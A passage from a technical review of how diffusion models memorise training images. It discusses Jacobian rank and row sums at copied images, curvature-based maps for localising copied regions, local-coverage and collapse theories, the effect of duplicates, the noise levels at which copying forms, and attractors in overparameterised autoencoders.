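Zhang and colleagues compare Jacobians at copied and new images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, EDM and their own small network, the last two at $\sigma = 0.2$. They describe the Jacobian around copied images as "noticeably low-rank" in the main text and as "extremely low-rank" and dominated by the copied picture in an appendix. Around new images, the Jacobian reflects the statistics of the data and the output is smoother. They conclude that a large model can memorise in some local regions and generalise in others, using the same two mechanisms as the small network.

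The evidence for this is a single figure with one panel per model. The text doesn't give ranks, singular values or the number of images examined, and it doesn't compare the copies with new images that are equally plain. This is very little support for a claim about how large models work in general, though the claim could still be right.

In the small network, the copied picture dominates the Jacobian because the network has no additive constants. Nothing forces this in Stable Diffusion or EDM, so there it would be a real resemblance. But Zhang and colleagues also say that the model denoises copies with near-perfect certainty, and an ideal denoiser that is perfectly certain has a Jacobian of zero. Both statements can be true if the leading singular value is tiny, which would make the Jacobian close to the empirical denoiser's. They can also both be true if the value is close to 1 because of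 how the network is built. A picture of the leading direction looks the same in both cases, so the size of the singular value is needed to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues' measurements showed that low rank is also normal for new images, so the useful measurement is how much lower the rank is at copies.

### Pictures that are simple in themselves

The manifold memorisation hypothesis addresses this directly, and *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from it. A manifold here is a curved surface in image space, possibly of many dimensions, on which the plausible images lie. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which one can move and stay on the surface. At low noise, roughly that many singular values of the denoiser's Jacobian are close to 1.

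The theory compares the dimension of the model's surface with that of the true one, and separates two cases:

- In overfitting-driven memorisation, the model's dimension is lower than the true dimension. The model has lost freedom that the data have.
- In data-driven memorisation, the two dimensions agree and both are small. The model is right, and the data leave little room to vary.

The disk images of Kadkhodaie and colleagues illustrate the data-driven case. Each disk is described by five parameters, so the rank stays low even for a perfect denoiser, however many disks it was trained on. A rank of five therefore doesn't indicate a fault here, though it would be suspicious for a crowded street scene.

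If a picture occurs 50 times in a training set, one can say that the distribution concentrates on that point, and the original theory counts such copies as data-driven. It would therefore not classify the duplicates stored in Zhang and colleagues' small network as overfitting. Kim and Lee treat duplication as an accident of sampling and exclude it from the data-driven category. Their choice is more useful for someone who wants to know whether a model reproduces a particular photograph.

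In practice nobody knows the true dimension at a photograph, so the comparison needs a substitute for it.

### Directions lost one after another

Varying the amount of training data allows a comparison. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on subsets of five image collections: two of small greyscale images, CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and churches. For each collection, they used 38 training set sizes, from two images up to the whole collection. They estimated the local dimension at a very low noise level by counting the directions in which the score hardly changes.

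The dimension was stable with around 10,000 or more training images. It fell gradually as the number decreased from 10,000 to 1,000, and approached zero with still fewer. A model that switched abruptly from modelling the population to copying individual pictures would show a sudden drop instead. In the intermediate range, the generated images also looked foggy and washed out, although this was not evident for faces.

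Extending the two-point example to four points shows how the local linear map can lose directions separately. The training points are the corners of a rectangle, $(\pm1,\ \pm0.5)$, so the empirical denoiser treats each coordinate independently. The table compares its slopes at a corner with those of the best denoiser for a Gaussian with the same variances.

| Direction | Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Empirical, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Empirical, $\sigma = 0.25$ |
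|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide ($\pm1$) | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| narrow ($\pm0.5$) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.005 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the empirical denoiser already holds the wide coordinate fixed but still lets through 42% of a small change in the narrow one. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it holds both fixed. The wide coordinate becomes fixed first because points that lie further apart are easier to tell apart through the noise. The Gaussian denoiser, by contrast, preserves changes in the wide direction best.

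Achilli and colleagues found the same order in 30 dimensions. Their artificial data varied in seven directions, two with variance 1 and five with variance 0.3. As the noise fell, a network trained on a limited sample first picked out the two wide directions, then all seven, and finally only the five narrow ones. A network trained on enough data kept all seven directions. The numerically computed empirical denoiser and an approximate theory from the physics of disordered systems both showed the same stages as the network that overfitted its limited sample.

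The theory also estimates the noise level $\sigma_c$ at which the empirical denoiser starts to depend on individual training points. For $n$ training points whose variances along perpendicular directions are $\lambda_i$, and an input with coordinates $x_i$ measured from the mean,

$$\sigma_c^4 \approx \frac{1}{2\log n}\left(\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i^2+\sum_i\lambda_i x_i^2\right).$$

This version requires $\log n$ to be large compared with the number of dimensions; otherwise one has to solve an implicit equation. The second sum depends on the input. An input far from the mean along a wide direction reaches its threshold at higher noise than one near the mean. At a noise level between the two thresholds, the empirical denoiser therefore depends on individual examples at the far input and on the broad statistics of the data at the near one. This supports the idea of memorisation by region, but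 only for an ideal denoiser on Gaussian data, not for a trained image model.

The measurements on image models are less informative about regions. Achilli and colleagues took all of them around the all-zero input, which is not a photograph, and compared different networks there. They did not compare copied and new images within a network.

### Which pixels are fixed

Rank also doesn't show where in a picture the copying occurs. Kim and Lee give the example of two 64-by-64 images with the same local dimension, each able to vary in 64 directions. The first varies across the whole image, through changes in shape, pose or lighting. The second varies only within one 8-by-8 patch, and its other 4,032 pixels are fixed and match a training image, so only the second contains a copied region.

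They look instead at the diagonal of the Jacobian. By the covariance identity, the entry $J_{ii}$ is the remaining variance of pixel $i$ divided by $\sigma^2$. They express it as a curvature of the log density,

$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p_\sigma}{\partial y_i^2} = \frac{1-J_{ii}}{\sigma^2},$$

which is high where the pixel has little freedom.

A prompt that asks for a black background also produces high curvature, because nearly every acceptable picture has black pixels there. To remove this effect, Kim and Lee subtract the curvature of a baseline that fits the data more loosely. The baseline is either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version with less training (Stable Diffusion 1.1 for version 1.4, and 2.0 for version 2.1). The curvature from a plain background is high in both models and largely cancels, while the curvature from a region that the full model has fitted too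 closely remains.

They tested this on prompts known to reproduce a fixed part of a training image while the rest varies. The score is the area where the predicted and true copied regions overlap, divided by the area of their union. They also averaged each map over the image to detect prompts that cause copying. The detection columns give the AUROC and the share of these prompts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

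| Map | Overlap, SD 1.4 | Overlap, SD 2.1 | Detection, SD 1.4 | Detection, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole image marked as copied | 0.560 | 0.649 | – | – |
| attention to the end of the prompt | 0.751 | 0.933 | 0.886, 39.0% | 0.945, 87.7% |
| raw curvature | 0.586 | 0.649 | 0.861, 8.2% | 0.775, 0.0% |
| minus the model without a prompt | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.997, 98.2% | 0.995, 95.0% |
| minus the less-trained model | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.989, 90.0% | 0.996, 96.3% |

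Raw curvature is hardly better than marking the entire picture, but subtracting either baseline makes it accurate. This result shows most clearly how much a picture's simplicity can distort a measurement of its local map. The overlap scores are somewhat inflated because Kim and Lee chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test images themselves. Version 2.1 is also an easy case for some methods because about 85% of its known memorised prompts begin with the name of one flooring company, and many of the pictures show plain floors.

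Stable Diffusion 2.0 is also known to memorise, yet it still works as a baseline for version 2.1. Kim and Lee take this to mean that curvature keeps rising with further training after copying has begun. If the baseline fitted a picture as tightly as the full model does, the signal would cancel completely.

### Row sums inside and outside a copied region

*JaRS* avoids the second model by using row sums of the Jacobian, which measure how much each output pixel changes when the whole input brightens uniformly. A plain wall is the simplest example of why row sums are preferable to the diagonal. If a denoiser estimates each pixel of the wall by averaging $N$ noisy pixels, each weight is $1/N$. When $N$ is large, the diagonal entry is therefore close to zero, as it would be for a stored pixel. But the weights still add up to 1, whereas those for a stored pixel add up to zero.

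For a region of $N$ pixels that share one unknown brightness, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, the row sum of the best denoiser is

$$g = \frac{N\tau^2}{\sigma^2+N\tau^2}.$$

With 100 pixels, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the row sum is 0.97 and the diagonal entry is only 0.01. If the model has nearly fixed the brightness, with $\tau = 0.01$, the row sum falls to 0.04. The difference between the two row sums is much smaller when the noise is very high or very low. At $\sigma = 10$ even the ordinary wall has a row sum of only 0.08, and at $\sigma = 0.01$ even the nearly fixed one has a row sum of 0.99.

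The experiments computed complete Jacobians at intermediate noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a diffusion transformer trained on 70,000 faces. A tenth of the faces had a watermark pasted into them, and 20 pictures in the training set were duplicated 100 times each. The table gives median row sums over 30 images from the transformer and 37 from Stable Diffusion.

| Part of the image | Face transformer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
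|---|---|---|
| new image | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| new part of a partly copied image | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| copied part | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| wholly copied image | 0.45 | 0.54 or 0.58 |

(The two values in the last cell are for copies that appear under their own caption and under a different one.)

These figures are better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' appendix that the local map differs at copies, because they come with a number of images and a comparison within the same picture. They also show that the Jacobian at a copy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is far from zero at these noise levels. A uniform shift of the input still passes through at about half strength, whereas the empirical denoiser would block it almost entirely once it had settled on an image.

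In the bias-free network, the size of this drop would depend on the stored image. The network's map near a stored image projects onto that image, so the average row sum is close to $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, where $m$ is the mean pixel value and $s$ the standard deviation of the pixels. An image with $m = 0.5$ and $s = 0.25$ would have an average row sum of 0.8, almost as high as new images in Stable Diffusion. A model that copies may therefore have a Jacobian dominated by the stored image without a low row sum, or the reverse.

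The regional account, which labels a whole neighbourhood of the input "memorising" or "generalising", can also be too coarse for partly copied images. A noisy image is one point in input space and has one Jacobian, but for these images some rows of that Jacobian have shrunk while others look just as they do for new images. The same local map copies a watermark and generates a new face around it.

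### Which baselines remove the effect of simple images

Row sums located copied parts very well in images known to contain them. The overlap was 0.969 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.980 for version 2.1, against 0.900 and 0.943 for the best of Kim and Lee's maps under the same procedure. Adding new images to the test for version 1.4 reduced the overlap to 0.619. Row sums remove the effect of averaging over smooth areas, but they can still drop without any copying when content, such as a uniform studio background, is so predictable that the model fixes its brightness too.

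*JaRS* deals with this by first checking, from an earlier denoising step, whether the image contains any copied content, and returning an empty map if it doesn't. This raised the score to 0.983 when new images were included. The two-stage method was the most accurate in eight of ten combinations of model and test set. Its one clear loss was on Realistic Vision, a Stable Diffusion variant, when the test included whole-image copies (0.850 against 0.951). Unlike Kim and Lee's published method, it also needs some labelled copies to choose its denoising steps.

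Part of the improvement that Kim and Lee attribute to subtraction comes from the choice of noise level. They measured curvature at the final step. *JaRS* repeated the test with a step and summary statistic chosen on separate examples, and raw curvature then detected copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.960 for the row sums. The test sets were not identical, but 0.982 is much higher than the earlier 0.861. On the face transformer, raw curvature reached only 0.844, while subtracting an earlier checkpoint gave 1.000.

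So the model without a prompt is a good baseline for text-to-image models, provided it doesn't produce the same copy without the prompt. An earlier checkpoint also works for models that don't take prompts, if the developer has released one that had not yet fitted the picture as tightly. Neither baseline shows directly what the Jacobian would have been without the picture in the training set. Finding that out would require training a second network without the picture and comparing the two networks' Jacobians at the same noisy image, much as van den Burg and Williams compared probabilities.

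## Which data a diffusion model memorises, and at which noise levels

The Jacobian can help show that a network has copied a training image, but not why it copied that image rather than another. Many theories don't address this question because they treat memorisation as a property of the whole model, which stops copying once its training set is large enough.

### When the whole model switches

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) works out when the empirical denoiser begins to copy training images. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) restates the argument in terms of volume. At a given noise level, noisy images from the population fill a certain volume, and the noise around each training image fills a small ball. If the total volume of the balls is larger than the volume the population fills, the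 balls must overlap, and the denoiser averages many training images. As the noise falls, the balls shrink and separate, and the denoiser begins to return single training images. Biroli and colleagues call this the collapse.

For $n$ training points from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, the balls are separate when

$$n < \left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

Avoiding the collapse at noise levels down to $\sigma = 1$ takes about 32 points with ten directions, and about $10^{462}$ with 3,072, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image. Photographs have far fewer independent directions than pixel values, but the number of points needed still grows exponentially with the number of directions. Biroli and colleagues conclude that practical models avoid copying because they learn a smoother function than the empirical denoiser.

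Trained networks need much less data. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) calls this a fundamental mystery, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the required number of images grows only linearly with the intrinsic dimension of the data. Favero (2025) offers a partial explanation in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. If the data consist of small parts that combine into larger ones, a model can learn the parts and recombine them, and the number of examples it needs grows polynomially with the dimension.

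Experiments find a fairly quick switch from copying training images to producing new ones as the training set grows. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the share of one U-Net's generated images that were new rose from 34% with 512 training examples to 100% with 1,024. For a larger U-Net, it rose from 17% to 84%. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also finds that larger networks need more data before they stop copying, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. Near the switch, the networks in that study also produced "spurious patterns", a term from research on associative memory for stable outputs that match no stored example. These patterns became common and then rare again as the training set grew.

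Even so, the smaller cosmology network trained on 512 examples produced both new images and images that failed the test for novelty. A theory of the whole model can predict roughly where this mixture occurs, but not which of the 512 examples the network copies.

### Counting neighbours

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, make the prediction separately for each point in image space. They start from kernel density estimation, which estimates a probability density by placing a bump of fixed width on every data point and adding up the bumps. The empirical denoiser corresponds exactly to such an estimate, with Gaussian bumps whose width is the noise level.

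Biroli and Mézard (2024) had already studied how many bumps contribute to the estimate at a typical point in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*. When the bumps are wide, a great many each contribute a little, but below a critical width, a few nearby points supply almost the whole sum. In the distributions they analyse, the surroundings of every typical point are statistically alike, so the change happens at the same width for all of them. They add that a distribution with several separate modes may need its own analysis for each mode.

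Merger and Goldt let the surroundings differ. They define the local coverage of a point $x$ as the share of the data distribution $\rho$ that lies within distance $h$ of it:

$$p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \int_{\|x'-x\|\le h} \rho(x')\,dx'.$$

With $P$ training images, the expected number within that distance is $P\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. For 10,000 training images, a coverage of 1 in 100 gives 100 expected neighbours, which the denoiser can blend into something new. A coverage of 1 in a million gives 0.01 expected neighbours, so there is a 99% chance that no training image lies within that distance. If one does, it is almost certainly the only one, so the denoiser cannot blend it with others.

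In this example the number of neighbours changes gradually with the coverage. The theory turns this into a sharp boundary by letting the number of dimensions $N$ grow, with $P = e^{\alpha N}$ and $p_{\mathrm{in}} \approx e^{\nu N}$. The expected number of neighbours is then

$$P\,p_{\mathrm{in}} \approx e^{(\alpha+\nu)N}.$$

If $\alpha+\nu$ is 0.01, this is 2.7 in 100 dimensions and about $2\times10^{13}$ in 3,072 dimensions. If $\alpha+\nu$ is $-0.01$, it is 0.37 in 100 dimensions and practically zero in 3,072. In 3,072 dimensions, a tiny difference in coverage can therefore change the number of neighbours from practically zero to trillions.

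Merger and Goldt prove the result for bumps that are constant inside a ball and zero outside it. The density estimate approaches the true density averaged over the ball where $\alpha+\nu$ is positive, and is zero with near certainty where $\alpha+\nu$ is negative. (The ball's radius has to grow like $\sqrt{N}$ to keep its volume from changing exponentially; the fixed radius $2\pi e$ in the published version looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.) The theorem is about the density estimate, and the link to copying is an interpretation, in which any probability that a model assigns to such an empty region must be concentrated on the few training images there.

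The criterion is also very sensitive to $h$. If the data near a point vary in ten directions, halving $h$ divides the coverage by about 1,000, so 100 expected neighbours become 0.1. By the end of generation the bumps are so narrow that the empirical denoiser copies every training image, even those in crowded regions. A trained network can copy some images and not others only if it keeps blurring its training data at some finite width. Merger and Goldt don't estimate that width, so their experiments test the weaker prediction that networks copy isolated images more often than crowded ones.

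### Isolated and crowded training images

They trained U-Nets on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and on 32-by-32 grey versions of CelebA faces, for a million steps each, and generated 4,000 images from every network. They measured how isolated a training image $x$ is by its sparsity,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10N}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\|x-x_i\|^2,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ are its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For each generated image they computed the dominance, $\log(d_2/d_1)$, from its distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. The usual one-third test for a copy amounts to a dominance above $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. They then assigned each generated image to its nearest training image and averaged the dominance for each training image.

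Dominance rose steadily with sparsity for generated images but hardly changed when Merger and Goldt repeated the calculation with real test images. They made this comparison because the way the data are spread out could in principle produce the same rise without copying.

With very little training data, the networks produced only copies. With more, the same network produced both copies and new images, and the copies came mostly from isolated training images. Copying disappeared first where the data were dense. With still more data, copying became rarer everywhere and depended less on how sparse the data were. Results on the faces were similar.

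The networks also copied some categories of picture more than others. Those trained on CIFAR-10 copied trucks and cars more than ships and aeroplanes, which lie closer together, probably because so many have a plain blue background. In CelebA, the networks copied portraits with hats more than those without, and the portraits with hats were more varied. Only about 5% of the portraits include a hat, so rarity may also contribute, since a rare kind of picture has fewer neighbours at any given distance. In an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits, the digits lay closer together and the networks copied them less.

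The ratio test exaggerates the effect somewhat. If a network reproduces two training images with the same small error, the output near the more isolated one is more likely to count as a copy, because its second-nearest training image is further away. The test-image baseline doesn't remove this bias, because test images are not imperfect reproductions of anything. A fixed distance threshold would be a useful check. The estimates for single training images are also rough, since 4,000 generated images can't cover the 20,000 images in the largest training set of faces.

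Merger and Goldt acknowledge that copying changes gradually with sparsity, whereas their theory predicts a sharp boundary. They suspect that the finite number of dimensions causes this, but note that some randomness could remain even in the infinite-dimensional limit. They also list the shape of the bumps and the choice of distance as limitations. A network may in effect compare images by learned features, and two images that are far apart in pixels can be close in those features.

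### Duplicated images have weight but no neighbours

The evidence on duplicates seems to contradict this. If a training set contains 100 copies of a picture, the data are extremely dense there and the sparsity measure is zero, yet models are especially likely to reproduce such pictures. Nasr and colleagues generated 175 million images from Stable Diffusion, using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images. Among the outputs, they identified 94 of those training images by distance and a few more by eye. Most of the identified images occurred at least 100 times in the training set. They make up less than one in a million of the 160 million training images, though the search favoured duplicates.

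The two findings are compatible because duplicates add weight at a point without adding anything different to blend it with. In the empirical denoiser, $m$ identical copies of $x_1$ act as one candidate with weight proportional to

$$m\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-x_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For example, let $\sigma = 1$ and suppose a noisy image is at distance 5 from a picture with 100 copies and at distance 4 from a picture that occurs once. The duplicated picture gets 53% of the weight even though it is further away. A hundred different pictures nearby would also pull the denoiser's output towards their average, but that average would not match any one of them.

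Merger and Goldt's theory assumes independent draws from a smooth density, which excludes exact duplicates. Their criterion is therefore best applied to a real collection by counting distinct neighbours and treating repetition as a separate influence. Treating repetition separately is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' small network, which can give a duplicated example its own unit. Near-duplicates, such as slightly different crops of one photograph, are an intermediate case, because their average is a new image but only a blurrier version of the same photograph.

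Duplicates also account for only part of the copying. Nasr and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 training images among about a million generated ones. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the training set and retrained the model, the number fell to 986. They also tried to extract 500 unusual training images from Imagen, a larger Google model, and recovered three that occurred only once in its training set. The same procedure extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set, so being unusual is not enough for an image to be copied.

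StyleGAN and diffusion models copy many of the same images. A StyleGAN that Nasr and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 copied 361 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models copied. Chance alone would give an overlap of about ten. StyleGAN doesn't denoise, so the overlap suggests that the data partly determine which images a model copies. It doesn't show which property of the data matters, and isolation is only one candidate.

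### The noise levels at which copying forms

Every generation run passes through many noise levels, and a network need not memorise at all of them. Dodson and colleagues compared two networks for CIFAR-10, one trained on 1,000 images and the other on 50,000. Under the one-third test, 92.2% of the first network's samples were copies and none of the second's were. They then generated 256 images with one network but switched to the other for part of the run:

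| Main network | Copies with no swap | Other network used above $\sigma = 8.4$ | between 0.14 and 8.4 | below 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 92.2% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| 50,000 images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

Only the middle range of noise levels determines the outcome. The 91.0% at the top right is unsurprising, because by that stage the picture is already a near-copy and any good denoiser will barely change it. The 0.0% below it is more informative, because it shows that at light noise even the network trained on 1,000 images does not move a new picture towards its training set.

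Dodson and colleagues added noise to unseen photographs and denoised them in a single step. Below $\sigma = 0.3$, nearly all of the empirical denoiser's outputs were copies of training images. The network trained on the same 1,000 images copied most often at noise levels between about 1 and 5, where at most 26% of its outputs were copies, and it produced almost no copies at very light noise. So a network can copy nearly every time it generates an image and still differ greatly from the empirical denoiser at light noise.

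In their explanation, memorisation requires one training image to have most of the weight in the empirical denoiser, which otherwise returns a blend of images. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest weight averages about 95% at $\sigma = 2.25$ and falls as the noise increases. At heavy noise the weights are spread out and the best denoiser is nearly linear, so there is little to copy.

The other condition is that the inputs the network meets in generation resemble those it met in training. In many dimensions, noise vectors of a given $\sigma$ nearly all have about the same length, so the noisy versions of a training image lie in a thin shell around it. For CIFAR-10 the shell's radius is roughly between $53\sigma$ and $58\sigma$. Take an unseen photograph at distance 10 from its nearest training image. Its noisy version is typically at distance

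$$\sqrt{10^2+3072\,\sigma^2}$$

from that training image. At $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 11.4, while the shell has a radius of only about 5.5. The noisy photograph enters the shell once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.6. At lighter noise, training says nothing directly about how the network should treat it, and many different functions fit the training data equally well.

Copying is therefore most likely at intermediate noise, where a single image dominates and the shells are wide enough to contain unseen images. Dodson and colleagues tested this by leaving those noise levels out of training. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, skipping $\sigma$ from 1 to 5 reduced the share of copies from 78.8% to 0.7%. Image quality also improved, with FID falling from 3.72 to 2.35. On 1,024 greyscale pictures of faces, skipping the widest range of noise levels they tried cut copying from 75% to 9%, and skipping a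 narrower range cut it to 43%. Both training sets are small, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the rare copies made by a model trained on millions of images.

Dodson and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of noisy unseen images that fall inside some shell, which is different from Merger and Goldt's local coverage. High local coverage discourages copying while high shell coverage makes it possible, so the two can seem to have opposite effects. Local coverage determines whether several training images share the weight, and shell coverage determines whether the network has learned those weights at the inputs it will receive.

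### Inputs in training and inputs in sampling

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the shells in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* to study where in image space a network departs from the empirical denoiser. They divided the distance from a noisy image to a training image by the typical length of the noise. For a noisy training image and its original, this ratio stays very close to 1. When SiT-XL generated ImageNet pictures, the ratio for the best-matching training image rose above 1 after a few steps, so the pictures were outside the shells for most of the run.

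Among four SiT models of different sizes, the larger ones were closer to the empirical denoiser inside the shells and further from it outside. Better training therefore does not bring a network closer to the empirical denoiser everywhere. The same pattern appeared with artificial Gaussian data, even though the best denoiser for that population is a single linear map plus a constant.

SiT-XL also returned to the original when Song and colleagues added noise to a training image, up to $t = 0.8$, and denoised it step by step. Here $t = 0$ is a clean image and $t = 1$ is pure noise. They take this as evidence that the model has memorised its training images inside the shells, although it generates new images when it starts from pure noise. But a good denoiser will also recover an unseen photograph if enough of it shows through the noise, so to establish memorisation one needs to know how much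 better the model recovers training images than unseen ones.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the training inputs matter. Song and colleagues trained networks to imitate the empirical denoiser of one fixed subset of ImageNet. They kept this target the same and varied the training inputs. When the inputs were noisy versions of that subset, as in ordinary training, the networks generated new images. When the inputs were noisy versions of a much larger set of images, the networks copied the subset. This happened with every architecture they tried.

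This limits what the theory of local coverage can explain. Kernel density estimation describes the empirical denoiser at every input, but a network learns that denoiser only near its training shells. Between the shells, the network's output depends on its design and training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of how a network behaves there.

### How long training lasts

Copying also takes time to develop. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of faces, and tracked image quality and the share of generated images that copied training images. Good images appeared after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times,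 a network produces good images without copying, and this period gets longer as the training set grows.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delay copying in proportion to their size, even when every training step uses the whole set. After a given number of such steps, every network has seen each of its images equally often, so the delay can't be explained by networks with fewer images seeing each one more often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the empirical denoiser, which at low noise changes abruptly between one training image and the next. Networks learn smooth functions first and need much longer to fit the abrupt changes.

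Wider networks reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. If the training set is large enough for the network's size, the network never copies training examples, however long it trains, because it can't represent the empirical denoiser. Marion and Wu conjecture that training time is the limit for most practical models, because memorising would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows.

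This complicates comparisons between training sets of different sizes. Merger and Goldt trained every network for a million steps. At the rate Bonnaire and colleagues found, that is more than three times what a network trained on 1,000 images needs to start copying, but only a sixth of what one trained on 20,000 needs. The rate won't carry over exactly, since the networks and optimisers differ, but copying probably declines with more data partly because larger sets get fewer training steps per image. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* makes the same point about its own fixed training budget. Comparisons between isolated and crowded images within one network avoid the problem.

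Stopping training before a model produces copies doesn't remove the influence of individual training images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that their networks drifted towards their own training faces while the error on unseen faces was still falling. They also measured this drift at fixed noise levels, by comparing two networks with separate training sets. Early in training, the two networks disagreed as much about noisy training images as about noisy unseen ones. By the time the error on unseen faces reached its minimum, the amount of disagreement clearly differed between the two kinds of image.

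They then used artificial sequences of 16 symbols, generated by a branching set of rules, for which they could calculate the best denoiser exactly. They added noise to a sequence, denoised it, and compared the result with what the best denoiser recovered, which is the comparison that Song and colleagues' experiment needs. Early in training, a network trained on 12,000 sequences recovered training and unseen sequences equally well relative to the best denoiser. When its test error was lowest, it recovered both better than before, but it recovered training sequences clearly better than unseen ones.

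The rules of this artificial data help explain why. The network first learned short-range patterns, for which the training set had enough examples. It then began to learn longer-range patterns, for which 12,000 sequences were too few, and filled in the missing information from the particular sequences it had. This biased the network towards those sequences but still improved its predictions on unseen data. The biased stage was longer with 5,000 sequences, and the bias was negligible with 70,000.

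Biroli and Mézard found a similar effect in density estimates made without a neural network. In the cases they analysed, the best estimate uses a bump width below the critical width, so a few nearby points supply most of the sum. The most accurate estimate from a limited sample can therefore depend strongly on individual examples.

Merger and Goldt cite Garnier-Brun and colleagues' claim that generalisation and memorisation can coexist, but the two groups found different kinds of coexistence. Merger and Goldt's networks produced exact copies of some training images alongside new pictures, while the outputs of Garnier-Brun and colleagues' face networks shifted towards the training data but remained new.

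## Whether memorised neighbourhoods are linear regions

Merger and Goldt predict where a network will copy from how the training data are spread out. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of the network itself. In an appendix, they write that a large model can use both of the small network's mechanisms "in distinct local regions". Their argument has four premises:

1. Large denoisers are approximately piecewise linear.
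2. Near any given input, such a denoiser resembles the small ReLU network.
3. The small network stores examples and general statistics in separate blocks of units.
4. The pieces of a large network are separate enough for it to do the same.

They conclude that one large network can memorise in some places and generalise in others, but whether this follows depends partly on how "place" is defined.

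### Regions, clusters, neighbourhoods and basins

A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes the same linear map plus the same constant. A data cluster is a group of similar training examples, regardless of what the network computes on them. A neighbourhood is the set of points within a stated distance of a given point. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which repeated denoising ends at the same output.

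Memorised neighbourhoods and linear regions differ in a one-dimensional version of the network that Zeno and colleagues analyse, with training points at 0 and 1. The network returns 0 for inputs $y$ up to 0.1, 1 for inputs above 0.9, and $1.25(y-0.1)$ in between.

| Term | In this example |
|---|---|
| linear regions | below 0.1; from 0.1 to 0.9; above 0.9 |
| data clusters | the point 0; the point 1 |
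| neighbourhood of 1 with radius 0.2 | from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| basins of attraction | below 0.5, ending at 0; above 0.5, ending at 1 |

The inputs 0.4 and 0.6 are in the same linear region, but repeated denoising takes them to different training points. The input 0.6 becomes 0.625 after one denoising step and exactly 1 after eight. The input 2 also ends at 1, although it is in a different linear region from 0.6.

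One basin can span any number of linear regions. Suppose we replace the straight line between 0.1 and 0.9 with a thousand short segments. The basins stay the same as long as the new curve lies below $f(y)=y$ to the left of 0.5 and above it to the right.

In Zhang and colleagues' small network, a cluster roughly coincides with a linear region because its members activate the same units. Zhang and colleagues consider this a fundamental reason why neural networks adapt so well to structured data. But in the digit classifiers that Sattelberg and colleagues examined, images almost never shared a region, so a cluster of similar digits was spread over many regions.

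### Autoencoders that store images as attractors

Basins of attraction are easiest to study in an autoencoder, a network trained to return its input. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, without adding noise, until the error was below $10^{-8}$. They then fed it damaged versions of the pictures and repeatedly applied it to its own output. This often recovered the original picture, even when half of it was corrupted. When it failed, it could end at a different training picture with similar content.

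All 500 pictures were attractors, meaning that repeated application leads back to the picture from every input close enough to it. To check this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the Jacobian. Suppose the network returns a picture $x$ unchanged, and let $J$ be its Jacobian there. For a small displacement $h$,

$$f(x+h) \approx x + Jh,$$

so after $k$ applications the displacement is about $J^k h$. If every eigenvalue of $J$ is below 1 in absolute value, the displacement shrinks to nothing and $x$ is an attractor. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, $x$ is not an attractor. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, 50 applications reduce a displacement to about 0.5% of its size, while an eigenvalue of 1.1 makes it over 100 times larger. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0 at both training points and 1.25 at 0.5, which the network also returns unchanged but which is not an attractor.

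Some of the autoencoders also had attractors that were not training examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found none of these in the network trained on 500 pictures, after starting from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 samples of pure noise.

Fitting a picture exactly doesn't make it an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and no constants, trained on a single example from specially chosen starting weights. If the example gives every hidden unit the input $v$ and the activation function is $\phi$, the largest eigenvalue is

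$$\frac{v\,\phi'(v)}{\phi(v)}.$$

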